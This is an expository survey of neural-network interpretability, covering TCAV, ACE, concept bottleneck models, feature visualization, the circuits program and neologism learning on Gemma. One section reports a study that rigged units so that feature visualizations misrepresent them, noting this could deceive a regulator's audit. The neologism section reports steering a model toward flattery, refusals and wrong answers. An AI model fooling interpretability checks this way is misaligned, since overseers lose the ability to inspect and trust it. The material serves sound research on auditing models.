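Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, so ten times as many random photos gives a tenth of the variance. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models were consistent with this. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then leveled off. They attribute this to inputs like photo B, whose derivatives are close to zero and can change sign no matter how precise the CAV is.

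They suggest that a user might see 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next and draw opposite conclusions. For a fixed number of random photos, they recommend splitting the photos over several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Someone who needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model by adding it to the model's activations, should put all the photos into one run.

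### What TCAV found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied relative TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using concept photos from existing collections and an image search engine. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The texture concept influenced the zebra label through earlier layers.

Other results pointed to bias. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the label "apron", and the scores for ping-pong balls supported other researchers' earlier observation that the label was tied to a particular race. The race signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output. The networks had not been trained to predict gender or race, and a heat map of an apron photo could not have shown either, which is a strong argument for letting users define their own concepts.

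The apron result is harder to interpret exactly, because the photos of women used to build the "female" CAV may differ from the comparison photos in clothing, setting or framing as well as gender. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a CAV entangled when it also responds to another concept, and they show in a skin cancer application that entanglement can make TCAV results impossible to interpret. They also found that the same concept can act differently from layer to layer, and that a CAV can depend on where in the image the concept appears. They recommend testing several layers and checking how related concepts overlap before trusting a score. The apron finding is therefore good evidence that something associated with photos of women raises the apron logit, and a reason to look at the training photos.

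The team also tested TCAV on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They got GoogLeNet-style classifiers to label a picture of near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an ordinary photo with invisible changes as a zebra with 99% confidence. In both cases, the pattern of TCAV scores across concepts differed from that of real zebras. Kim and colleagues thought that recording the usual scores for each class might help flag suspicious images, but they did not claim to have a defense.

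### A test with a known answer

For most networks, nobody knows which concepts the predictions depend on, so nobody can check an explanation against the truth. Kim and colleagues built a test case where they knew the truth approximately. They collected images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each, such as "cab" on a photo of a cab. They then trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 0 the caption always matched the photo, and at 0.3 there was a 30% chance that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced it.

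Such a network could learn to use the photo, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured accuracy again. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the photo. They then built an image CAV from each class's photos and a caption CAV from captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled.

TCAV agreed closely with this approximate ground truth. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the photo than on the caption, and the image concept scored high throughout. For cucumbers, reliance on the photo varied, and both the image concept's score and the accuracy without captions rose as the captions got noisier.

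The test was easier than real use of TCAV in one respect, because the researchers knew that only two cues were present and supplied a concept for each. A user investigating a real network has to guess what the cues are.

They next showed saliency maps of the same networks to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The study used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two kinds of map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker did six tasks about one network, one for each pairing of class and map type. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated on 10-point scales how important the photo and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

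Workers using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between the photo and the caption or picked the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led them to the correct answer, the other did not. For the cab network without noise, they judged the caption more important, although the network relied mainly on the photo.

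This is strong evidence that these heat maps didn't give these people the information they needed. It's weaker evidence for TCAV, because the comparison is between people reading heat maps and scores computed by software. No worker saw the TCAV scores, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would do with them.

### Grading eye disease

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can lead to blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4. Doctors assign these grades by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Integrated gradients had located the evidence for a grade on the retina, and TCAV could test which of the doctors' signs the network was sensitive to.

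For grade 4, the signs doctors use scored high and an unrelated sign scored low. For grade 1, the scores sometimes departed from medical practice. A type of aneurysm that points to a more serious grade scored fairly high, which fits the network's frequent mistake of grading mild cases as moderate. The one medical expert the team consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1. TCAV could not pass her correction to the model, but a later design that Kim worked on was built to let doctors make corrections.

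### Letting software propose the concepts

TCAV can only score concepts that somebody thinks to test. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method meant to remove the need to choose concepts by hand. Amirata Ghorbani was an intern at Google Brain, and Kim was a co-author. ACE takes a trained classifier and photos of one class and returns a ranked set of concepts, with no examples from the user.

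ACE first cuts each photo into pieces at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 segments), so that the pieces include textures, parts of objects and whole objects. It then resizes every piece, runs it through the network and groups the pieces whose activations at one layer lie close together. The experiments used 25 clusters per class. ACE kept the 40 most central pieces of each cluster and dropped clusters that came from only a few photos. Finally, it treats each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and computes a TCAV score for it.

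Ghorbani and colleagues wanted the clusters to be meaningful to people, coherent and important to the prediction. They tested each property on Inception V3 with 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos. Thirty participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labeled concepts. Naming the concepts was harder, with an average of 56% of participants describing a concept with the word most often given for it or a synonym.

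To test the concepts' importance, the researchers removed them from 1,000 new photos. Removing the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photos it had classified correctly before. Critics of such tests point out that altered photos are unlike the training data, but the researchers also removed concepts in a random order for comparison.

The top concept for the "basketball" label was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training photos, and 48 contained a jersey. Someone who tested only "ball" and "hoop" with TCAV would probably have missed this. The researchers also pasted the four top concepts of each class onto a blank image at random positions. Zebra skin, for example, was enough for the network to label the image a zebra. For 20 of the classes, the network gave the right label more than 80% of the time, compared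 with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 labels.

ACE still needs people to look at each group of image pieces and name the concept it shows. Occasionally a group made no sense, though never among a class's five most important concepts. Sometimes several groups seemed to show the same concept, as when ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces separately. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents these differently or the clustering had split them needlessly. ACE's concepts also have to be patches of pixels, which mostly rules out "female" and anything more abstract, so ACE is less useful than TCAV for questions about bias.

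### Building the concepts in

Both TCAV and ACE look for concepts in a network that someone trained without them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, changed the network instead. The work came mostly from Stanford, with Kim as a co-author. A concept bottleneck model has one layer with exactly as many units as there are concepts, and training pushes each unit to match its own concept. Everything after that layer sees only those units:

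$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = r(\hat{c})$$

The first part, $g$, turns an x-ray into estimates of concepts such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The second part, $r$, turns the estimates into a grade for arthritis. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the parts:

- Independent: train $g$ to predict the concepts, and train $r$ on the true concept values.
- Sequential: train $g$ first, then train $r$ on the values that $g$ predicts.
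- Joint: train both at once on the error in the final answer plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts, where a larger $\lambda$ keeps the units closer to their concepts.

They tested these models on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts that radiologists had graded, and on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing color. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model was no less accurate than an ordinary network, contrary to what many people expect of a readable model. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 on a grade that runs from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. On the birds it was less accurate, misidentifying the species in 19.9% of photos against 17.5% for the ordinary network. The other two kinds of bottleneck model got about 24% wrong.

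"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tested how well linear probes, the tool that produces a CAV, could recover the concepts from ordinary networks. The probes predicted the concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models, with an error of 0.68 against 0.53 on the knee concepts and 9% against 3% on the bird attributes. An inaccurate probe gives a CAV that only loosely represents its concept, so TCAV is more reliable for colors and stripes than for the fine distinctions a radiologist makes.

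The design also lets a user correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Real gains may be smaller, because no radiologist took part and the simulated corrections on the birds were always right.

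Bottleneck models also did better when a shortcut stopped working. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%, which is still poor.

A unit labeled with a concept may also carry other information. When Koh and colleagues gave the concepts too little weight in joint training on knee X-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. Evidently $r$ had come to depend on something in those units besides the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter version in which each unit must predict its concept and the concept must also predict the unit, which should leave less room for other information.

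The larger practical obstacle for bottleneck models is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, which TCAV never required. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists this among their main limitations. It also describes a way to turn concept words into vectors using CLIP, a model that handles both images and text. Each vector resembles a CAV but comes from a word instead of example photos.

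## Explaining a network by what its units respond to: feature visualization and Distill

TCAV and concept bottleneck models start with concepts that a person has named. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev, Ludwig Schubert, Shan Carter and their colleagues started with the network's own units and tried to find out what activates each one. This approach might reveal things the network has learned that nobody would think to test for. ACE also finds concepts without suggestions from a user, but it can only return pieces of existing photos, while Olah and his colleagues generated new images.

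### DeepDream

Mordvintsev and colleagues made their 2015 pictures by starting from random noise and gradually changing it to raise the network's output for a label such as "banana". This worked poorly until they also required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural photos.

They then tried a version without a label, in which they gave the network an ordinary photo, picked a layer, and changed the photo to strengthen whatever that layer was already responding to. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each round of changes made it look more like one and strengthened the response, until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, and higher layers produced whole objects. Most of the objects were animals because the network had trained mostly on pictures of animals.

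Google released the code in July 2015. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), an artist's page of experiments with it, lists "pig-snails", "camel-birds" and "puppy slugs" among the results. The pictures give a rough sense of how abstract a layer is, but they mix everything the layer responds to, so they don't explain any single unit.

### Making a picture of one unit

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) turned the idea into a method for individual parts of a network. The user first chooses an objective $a(x)$ to maximize over images $x$, such as the activation of one unit at one position in the grid, the activation of a whole channel, or a logit. Maximizing the sum of the squared activations in a layer gives DeepDream. Most of the paper's images maximize the activation of a channel.

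Software then starts from random noise and repeats one step, called gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Feature visualization adds this kind of gradient to the image, whereas a saliency map displays it. In the earlier toy model, $a(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$, if both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 1 and the gradient is (3, −1). One step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.8 and 0.4, which raises the activation to 2. More steps would make the first pixel as bright and the second as dark as the image format allows, which correctly shows what this unit responds to.

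In a real network, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine speckle that is meaningless to people, although the unit responds to it strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compared it to an optical illusion and thought it was closely related to adversarial examples. They did not fully understand the cause, but part of it seems to be that many layers shrink the grid by skipping positions or pooling neighboring ones, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient that reaches the image.

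Researchers had tried several fixes. Some penalized differences between neighboring pixels or blurred the image slightly at each step, which removes speckle but also weakens real edges. Others required that the image still activate the unit after small random changes. In *Feature Visualization*, the software shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels before computing each gradient.

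A further improvement concerns what the gradient acts on. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, and the software can adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. It scales them so that broad and fine waves carry equal energy, and it replaces red, green and blue with color axes that vary independently in the training photos. Taken together, the procedure looks for

$$\max_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(x(z))\big)\Big]$$

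where $z$ holds the wave strengths, $x(z)$ is the resulting image, $\tau$ is a random shift, scaling and rotation, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over such changes. Adjusting waves doesn't change which images are best, but it changes the steepest route to them, and the pictures came out faster and with less speckle. After 2,560 steps, Olah and his co-authors still could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

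Each fix adds assumptions about what images look like that don't come from the unit. The fix with the strongest assumptions is to search only among images from a second network trained to generate realistic photos. The results look best, but it becomes unclear which parts of the picture reflect the unit and which reflect the generator.

### One picture or several

A single generated image can mislead about what a unit responds to. An image generated to activate one GoogLeNet unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photos that activated it supported this interpretation, and they included a spoon with the color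 and texture of dog fur. Because the added term pushes the images to differ, it can also introduce unrelated things.

The argument for generating images, instead of only looking at the photos that activate a unit most, is that photos mix causes with things that merely accompany them. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photos alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. A generated image contains only what helped raise the activation. Later experiments tested whether generated images help people.

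The method also showed that a single unit can respond to unrelated things, as the images for one unit included cats, foxes and cars. A combination of units, or direction in activation space, might be better to visualize. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black and white mosaic, and even the images for random directions often looked meaningful, though less often than those for single units. But the three researchers admitted that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Kim and colleagues' concept vectors, from the same year, use a person's example photos to pick a direction.

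### Joining visualization to attribution

Mordvintsev's code grew into Lucid, an open-source TensorFlow library for feature visualization. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, with notebooks that anyone could run in a web browser without installing anything. Arvind Satyanarayan was a visiting researcher at Google Brain.

The article released with Lucid combined feature visualization, which shows what a part of a network responds to, with attribution, which scores how much that part contributed to an output. Neither method gives both kinds of information. The combined display gives each channel inside the network a score and labels it with a generated picture. For a photo of a dog, a reader might see a picture of floppy ears next to a number for how much that channel raised the logit of one breed. The number has the usual weaknesses of attribution,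 and the label can mislead if the picture misrepresents what the channel responds to.

Carter, Olah and three colleagues extended this in 2019 with the activation atlas. They recorded activations at one layer for a very large set of photos and arranged them on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of each average. Attribution shows which regions of the map support a given label. The atlas shows combinations of units that are active together on real photos, which pictures of single units leave out.

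### The journal

Much of this work appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal launched on March 20, 2017. Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in the journal that they started it because no research venue was dedicated to interactive diagrams and explanations, so people who made them often got no academic credit. Both were then at Google Brain, but the journal was independent, with support from DeepMind, OpenAI and YC Research. According to Y Combinator's article *Distill*, the journal would publish original research as well as explanations of known results.

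*Distill* managed its articles like software, with a repository for each on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reviewers commented through the repository's issue tracker, so readers could follow their exchanges with authors and suggest corrections after publication. Some articles came with notebooks in which readers could rerun and change the experiments. By August 2018, *Distill* had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers (Distill, 2018). About 6,000 had opened a notebook, around 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to one.

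Distill's editors were volunteers who spent 20 to 80 hours helping with an article and then had to accept or reject it. They also published their own work in the journal, which required special arrangements. For *Feature Visualization*, Ian Goodfellow, a steering committee member, ran the review. Some critics still saw the editors' articles as a kind of corruption, so the editors held back several pieces.

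In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors wrote that they were burnt out and no longer believed in the journal's founding theory. In their experience, open-minded institutions took unusual articles seriously wherever they appeared, and conservative ones ignored them even in a journal. They now thought authors should publish such work themselves.

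### The circuits program

In 2018, around the time he left Google Brain, Olah began trying to work out what units do by reading their weights. By March 2020 he, Schubert and Carter were at OpenAI, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the program in *Distill*. Olah later took this line of research to Anthropic. The essay makes three claims, which it labels speculative:

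1. Internal features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activation space, often single units, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect internal features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Similar internal features and circuits form in different networks and tasks.

The main example of the first claim is a family of units in an early layer of GoogLeNet that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that these units detect curves:

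- Images generated for them show curves.
- The photos that activate them most contain curves in the expected orientation, as do artificial test images.
- When the researchers rotated a photo, one unit gradually went quiet and the next in the family became active.
- Later units that use their output respond to things such as circles and spirals.
- The researchers set all the weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original units.

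The weights between curve detectors illustrate the second claim. The large positive weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation form the shape of a curve, so the later unit is most active when small pieces of curve line up along the whole arc. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the later unit with negative weights, which reduce its activation.

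A larger circuit for detecting dogs' heads spans four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and both feed into units that respond to either direction. A network could have reached a similar result by detecting eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced the more structured solution.

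The main obstacle to this approach is polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. One GoogLeNet unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret one at a time. Olah and colleagues also found a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads that information over several units that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has units. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders to separate these mixed features.

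The researchers called their evidence for the third claim "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors in four different kinds of image classifier, but they had not compared whole circuits across networks.

Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability to work like a natural science, with falsifiable claims. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The drawback is that each claim covers a tiny part of a network, and it is unclear how many would be needed to explain what a whole model does.

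### Do the pictures help people?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested feature visualization on people at the University of Tübingen. Participants saw reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet, then picked which of two new photos activated it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. With generated images as references, ten participants were right 82% of the time. With photos that strongly activated the channel, which the researchers had meant as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered more quickly and confidently.

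A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Pictures of channels that researchers had picked because they looked especially interpretable didn't help significantly more than pictures of random channels, so the good results aren't confined to hand-picked examples.

The photos had an advantage because the test images were also photos. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images, which seems right for a classifier used on photos. Accuracy would likely be lower in practice, though, because the test images came from the two extremes of each channel's activation.

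*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the remaining argument for generated images, that they reveal what causes a unit to activate. The experiment showed 323 Mechanical Turk participants two copies of a photo, each with a different place covered by a square in the average color of the pixels it hid, and asked which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell. Participants were right 68% of the time with generated images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no references. The researchers also took the test as experts and did not do clearly better with generated images either. Generated images carry some information about causes, but people got about as much from photos.

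*Feature Visualization* and most of the circuits work concerned GoogLeNet, a small network by later standards. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar human study of nine vision models, in which neither bigger models nor bigger datasets made units easier to interpret. The newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

### Pictures that mislead

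Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked the more basic question of whether a picture that people find helpful is necessarily accurate. Geirhos and Been Kim, a senior author, were at Google DeepMind.

They first built a unit that produces a false picture. Let $F$ be a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers and $D$ one that responds to donuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural photos and 0 for the artificial images that arise during feature visualization, and wired the three together in a way that amounts to

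$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photo, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals the feather unit. During feature visualization $E$ is 0, the second term vanishes and $A$ equals the donut unit. Anyone who visualizes $A$ sees donuts, although on photos it responds to feathers. With the same trick, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the pictures for the whole last layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different trick, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical pictures without any loss of accuracy.

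Geirhos and colleagues concede that few people would sabotage a network like this, though a company might do it to deceive a regulator's audit. The example matters more because it undermines an argument in *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* argues that feature visualization establishes a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it made the unit more active. The donut picture does have this link to $A$, but what activates a unit in a generated image may not be what activates it in photos.

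To see whether this happens in normal networks, Geirhos and colleagues generated images for the labels in GoogLeNet's last layer and compared the activations they caused in every earlier layer with those caused by real photos. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the typical similarity between photos of the same class and 0 is that between photos of different classes. In the first two thirds of the network, a generated cat was about as similar to photos of cats as to photos of airplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. The network therefore processes generated images largely differently from photos, even when it gives both the same label. The test used only images generated for the last layer, so it doesn't show that pictures of early units such as curve detectors are wrong.

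Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, even someone who knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations, can't reliably predict whether its activation on a new input will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, two units could each take a number between 0 and 1. One outputs the number itself, while the other's output rises slowly to 0.01 at an input of 0.9 and then steeply to 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their visualizations are identical, but at 0.9 one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.01. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every network, but it doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead, and it doesn't cover people who also see photos with intermediate activations.

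The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already written in 2017 that feature visualization "by itself" would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to form hypotheses and then checking those with other methods. Olah and colleagues did this for curve detectors, using the generated images as one of several arguments. They noted that some of the other tests take much more effort for high-level internal features such as dogs' heads.

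## Interpretability as communication between people and machines

With feature visualization, a person has to name what a unit responds to, such as "curves" or "dog's head". Been Kim came to doubt that such names fit. In her 2022 ICLR keynote and later work, she instead proposed treating interpretability as communication between people and machines.

### Two sets of concepts

Kim pictures two overlapping circles, H for the concepts that people have and M for those that machines have. Her usual example from M − H, the region of concepts that only machines have, is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in one game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move struck commentators as very strange and changed the course of the game, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk at a workshop on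 AI alignment, Kim (2023) added that players can perhaps explain the move in hindsight, in pages of detail, but still can't generalize it.

The TCAV paper had already acknowledged that part of a model might not translate into human concepts. In the newer framework, that part, M − H, became the main subject. TCAV can't reach it because a user has to supply the concepts. In the 2023 talk, Kim said that researchers, herself included, had "pretended M is H" when they developed feature attribution and feature visualization. She also expects harmful surprises to come from M − H, so studying it matters for safety as well as for gaining new knowledge.

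She compares learning a foreign concept to learning the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. To explain it properly, she would have to tell the listener a lot about Korean culture.

Kim thought a language between people and machines would probably not look like any human language, and that different kinds of task would need different languages. She wanted it to reflect the nature of machines and to expand what people know. The abstract of the ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, adds that researchers should study machines as scientific objects, both alone and together with people. The keynote gave an example of each. In one study, neural networks "saw" a whole triangle when shown only its three corners, as people do, but only after they had learned to generalize. In another, people played a cooking game with advice from a machine. Faulty advice still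 helped if it came with a goal, such as chopping tomatoes *for the pasta sauce*, but hurt performance more as a bare instruction.

Kim doesn't expect M and H ever to coincide, since two people's concepts don't either. She thinks human intelligence may be unable to grasp some of M, so people would have to choose which parts to learn. After the 2023 talk, a listener asked why researchers shouldn't restrict M instead of expanding H. Kim took the listener to be asking about learning all of M and answered that M was too big. The question is a good one, because concept bottleneck models do roughly what the listener suggested.

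The circles also simplify the relationship. Kim and her later co-authors expect that even concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would differ on careful inspection. If so, people and machines share almost no concepts exactly, and what matters is how closely a machine's concept resembles a human one.

### Three problems

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) turned this view into a research proposal in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. John Hewitt, a language model researcher, was then at Google DeepMind with the other two. The paper starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and it identifies three problems that researchers face.

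The conceptualization difference problem is that people and machines group and judge things differently. A model's notion of high-quality code, for example, may not match a programmer's. Researchers need a way to refer to the model's version before they can work out how the two differ. Kim and other colleagues had by then taught grandmasters some of the concepts of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Hewitt and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people can learn alien concepts.

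The abstraction problem is deciding how much detail an explanation should contain. A complete list of a network's computations is exact, but nobody considers it an understanding of the network. A statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position" is easy to grasp, but too vague to help anyone control the program or know when to trust it. Hewitt and colleagues think words solve this problem naturally. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and a word that applied to everything would carry no information. Words that stay in use, from the fairly precise "doomscroll" to the vaguer "vibe", are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

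Researchers are prone to confirmation bias because they want to find human-like concepts in networks. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. The name can lead people to assume that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would call it $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it is a machine's concept and probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet described. This seems a weak remedy, because the new label still contains the English word and so suggests its usual meaning.

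### Teaching a model a new word

Their proposed solution to all three problems is the neologism, a new word for a concept that existing words miss. Hewitt and colleagues tried it on Gemma, a family of language models that Google releases for anyone to download. Their method, neologism embedding learning, has three steps:

1. Add a new token $w$ to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding $E_w$. The starting values can be random or copied from an existing word.
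2. Collect prompts that use $w$ in otherwise ordinary English. Pair each prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$, which shows the intended meaning, and a rejected response $y_r$, which doesn't.
3. Adjust $E_w$ by gradient descent so that the model favors the chosen responses, and leave every other number in the model as it was.

In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

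where $\mathcal{L}$ is a preference loss, a number that falls as the model comes to favor the chosen response over the rejected one. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, a follow-up from Columbia University, write out a version called APO-up. Let $c$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the chosen response and $r$ the log-probability of the rejected one, with $c_0$ and $r_0$ for the original model. Then

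$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[(c-r)-(c_0-r_0)]\big) - \log\sigma\big(\beta[c-c_0]\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.2 in their experiments. The first term rewards a stronger preference for the chosen response than the original model had. The second keeps the model from achieving this merely by making both responses less likely. When nothing has changed, each term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, for a loss of 1.39. If training raises $c$ by 10 and leaves $r$ alone, both terms become $-\log\sigma(2) = 0.13$ and the loss falls to 0.25.

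Because the rest of the model is frozen, it handles prompts without the new word exactly as it did before. Soft prompting, an older technique, also trains embeddings on a frozen model, but it attaches them to every input. In this method, the user decides when to include the new word and can combine it with others.

Researchers can use a neologism to teach the model a human concept or to learn a concept from the model. To teach one, they choose responses that people want. To learn one, they choose responses based on the model's own behavior, then use the word to see what effect it has.

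Hewitt and colleagues tested two human concepts, the first of which was length. They asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, and the plain Gemma model never met these limits on the test questions. When a trained token replaced the word "ensure" in the request, many more answers met them. The request still gave the word limits in ordinary English, so the new word apparently taught Gemma to follow an instruction that it already had the vocabulary to read.

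The other human concept was variety. For the training examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, wrote a series of responses to each of many general questions, each meant to differ from those before it. In the test, the model had to find the correct whole number from 1 to 9 and could guess repeatedly. Guessing uniformly at random finds the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, which is $1-(8/9)^{10}$. Without the new word, Gemma reached only about 20% after 100 guesses because it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and one of those is correct in only 22% of cases. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and it was much more likely to succeed. The game is a toy problem, but the word carried over to it from training questions that had nothing to do with guessing numbers.

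For the opposite direction, they wanted a word for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Requests for an "extremely" good answer in this sense produced effusive, richly worded text. Requests for an "extremely not" good recipe for tiramisu produced a refusal. Training had never included a "not", but refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest. Across 50 samples of each, Gemma gave the "extremely good" answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

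The difference is in the expected direction, and it may have been smaller because Gemma gave a 4 to almost everything. But the test compared the new word with its own negation, not with the plain English "good", so it doesn't show that the new word conveys anything "good" doesn't. People also still have to do most of the interpretation, by reading the answers and guessing what the word means.

### Asking the model what the word means

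A second Google DeepMind paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), made that work easier. The researchers trained new words for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and then asked the model what the words meant, which they call self-verbalization. For a word trained to produce wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such answers lack "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content, although no training example had described the word.

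A model's description of a word could be made up, so the researchers checked it with what they call plug-in evaluation. They put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 other questions. The score is the share of the gap closed between the model's normal behavior and the training examples:

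$$\frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{normal score}}{\text{score of training examples} - \text{normal score}}$$

A result above 100% means that the answers went further than the examples did.

| Concept | New word | Written description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
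| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a twelve-item questionnaire. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have picked up on how Gemma wrote its answers, not only on what they described.

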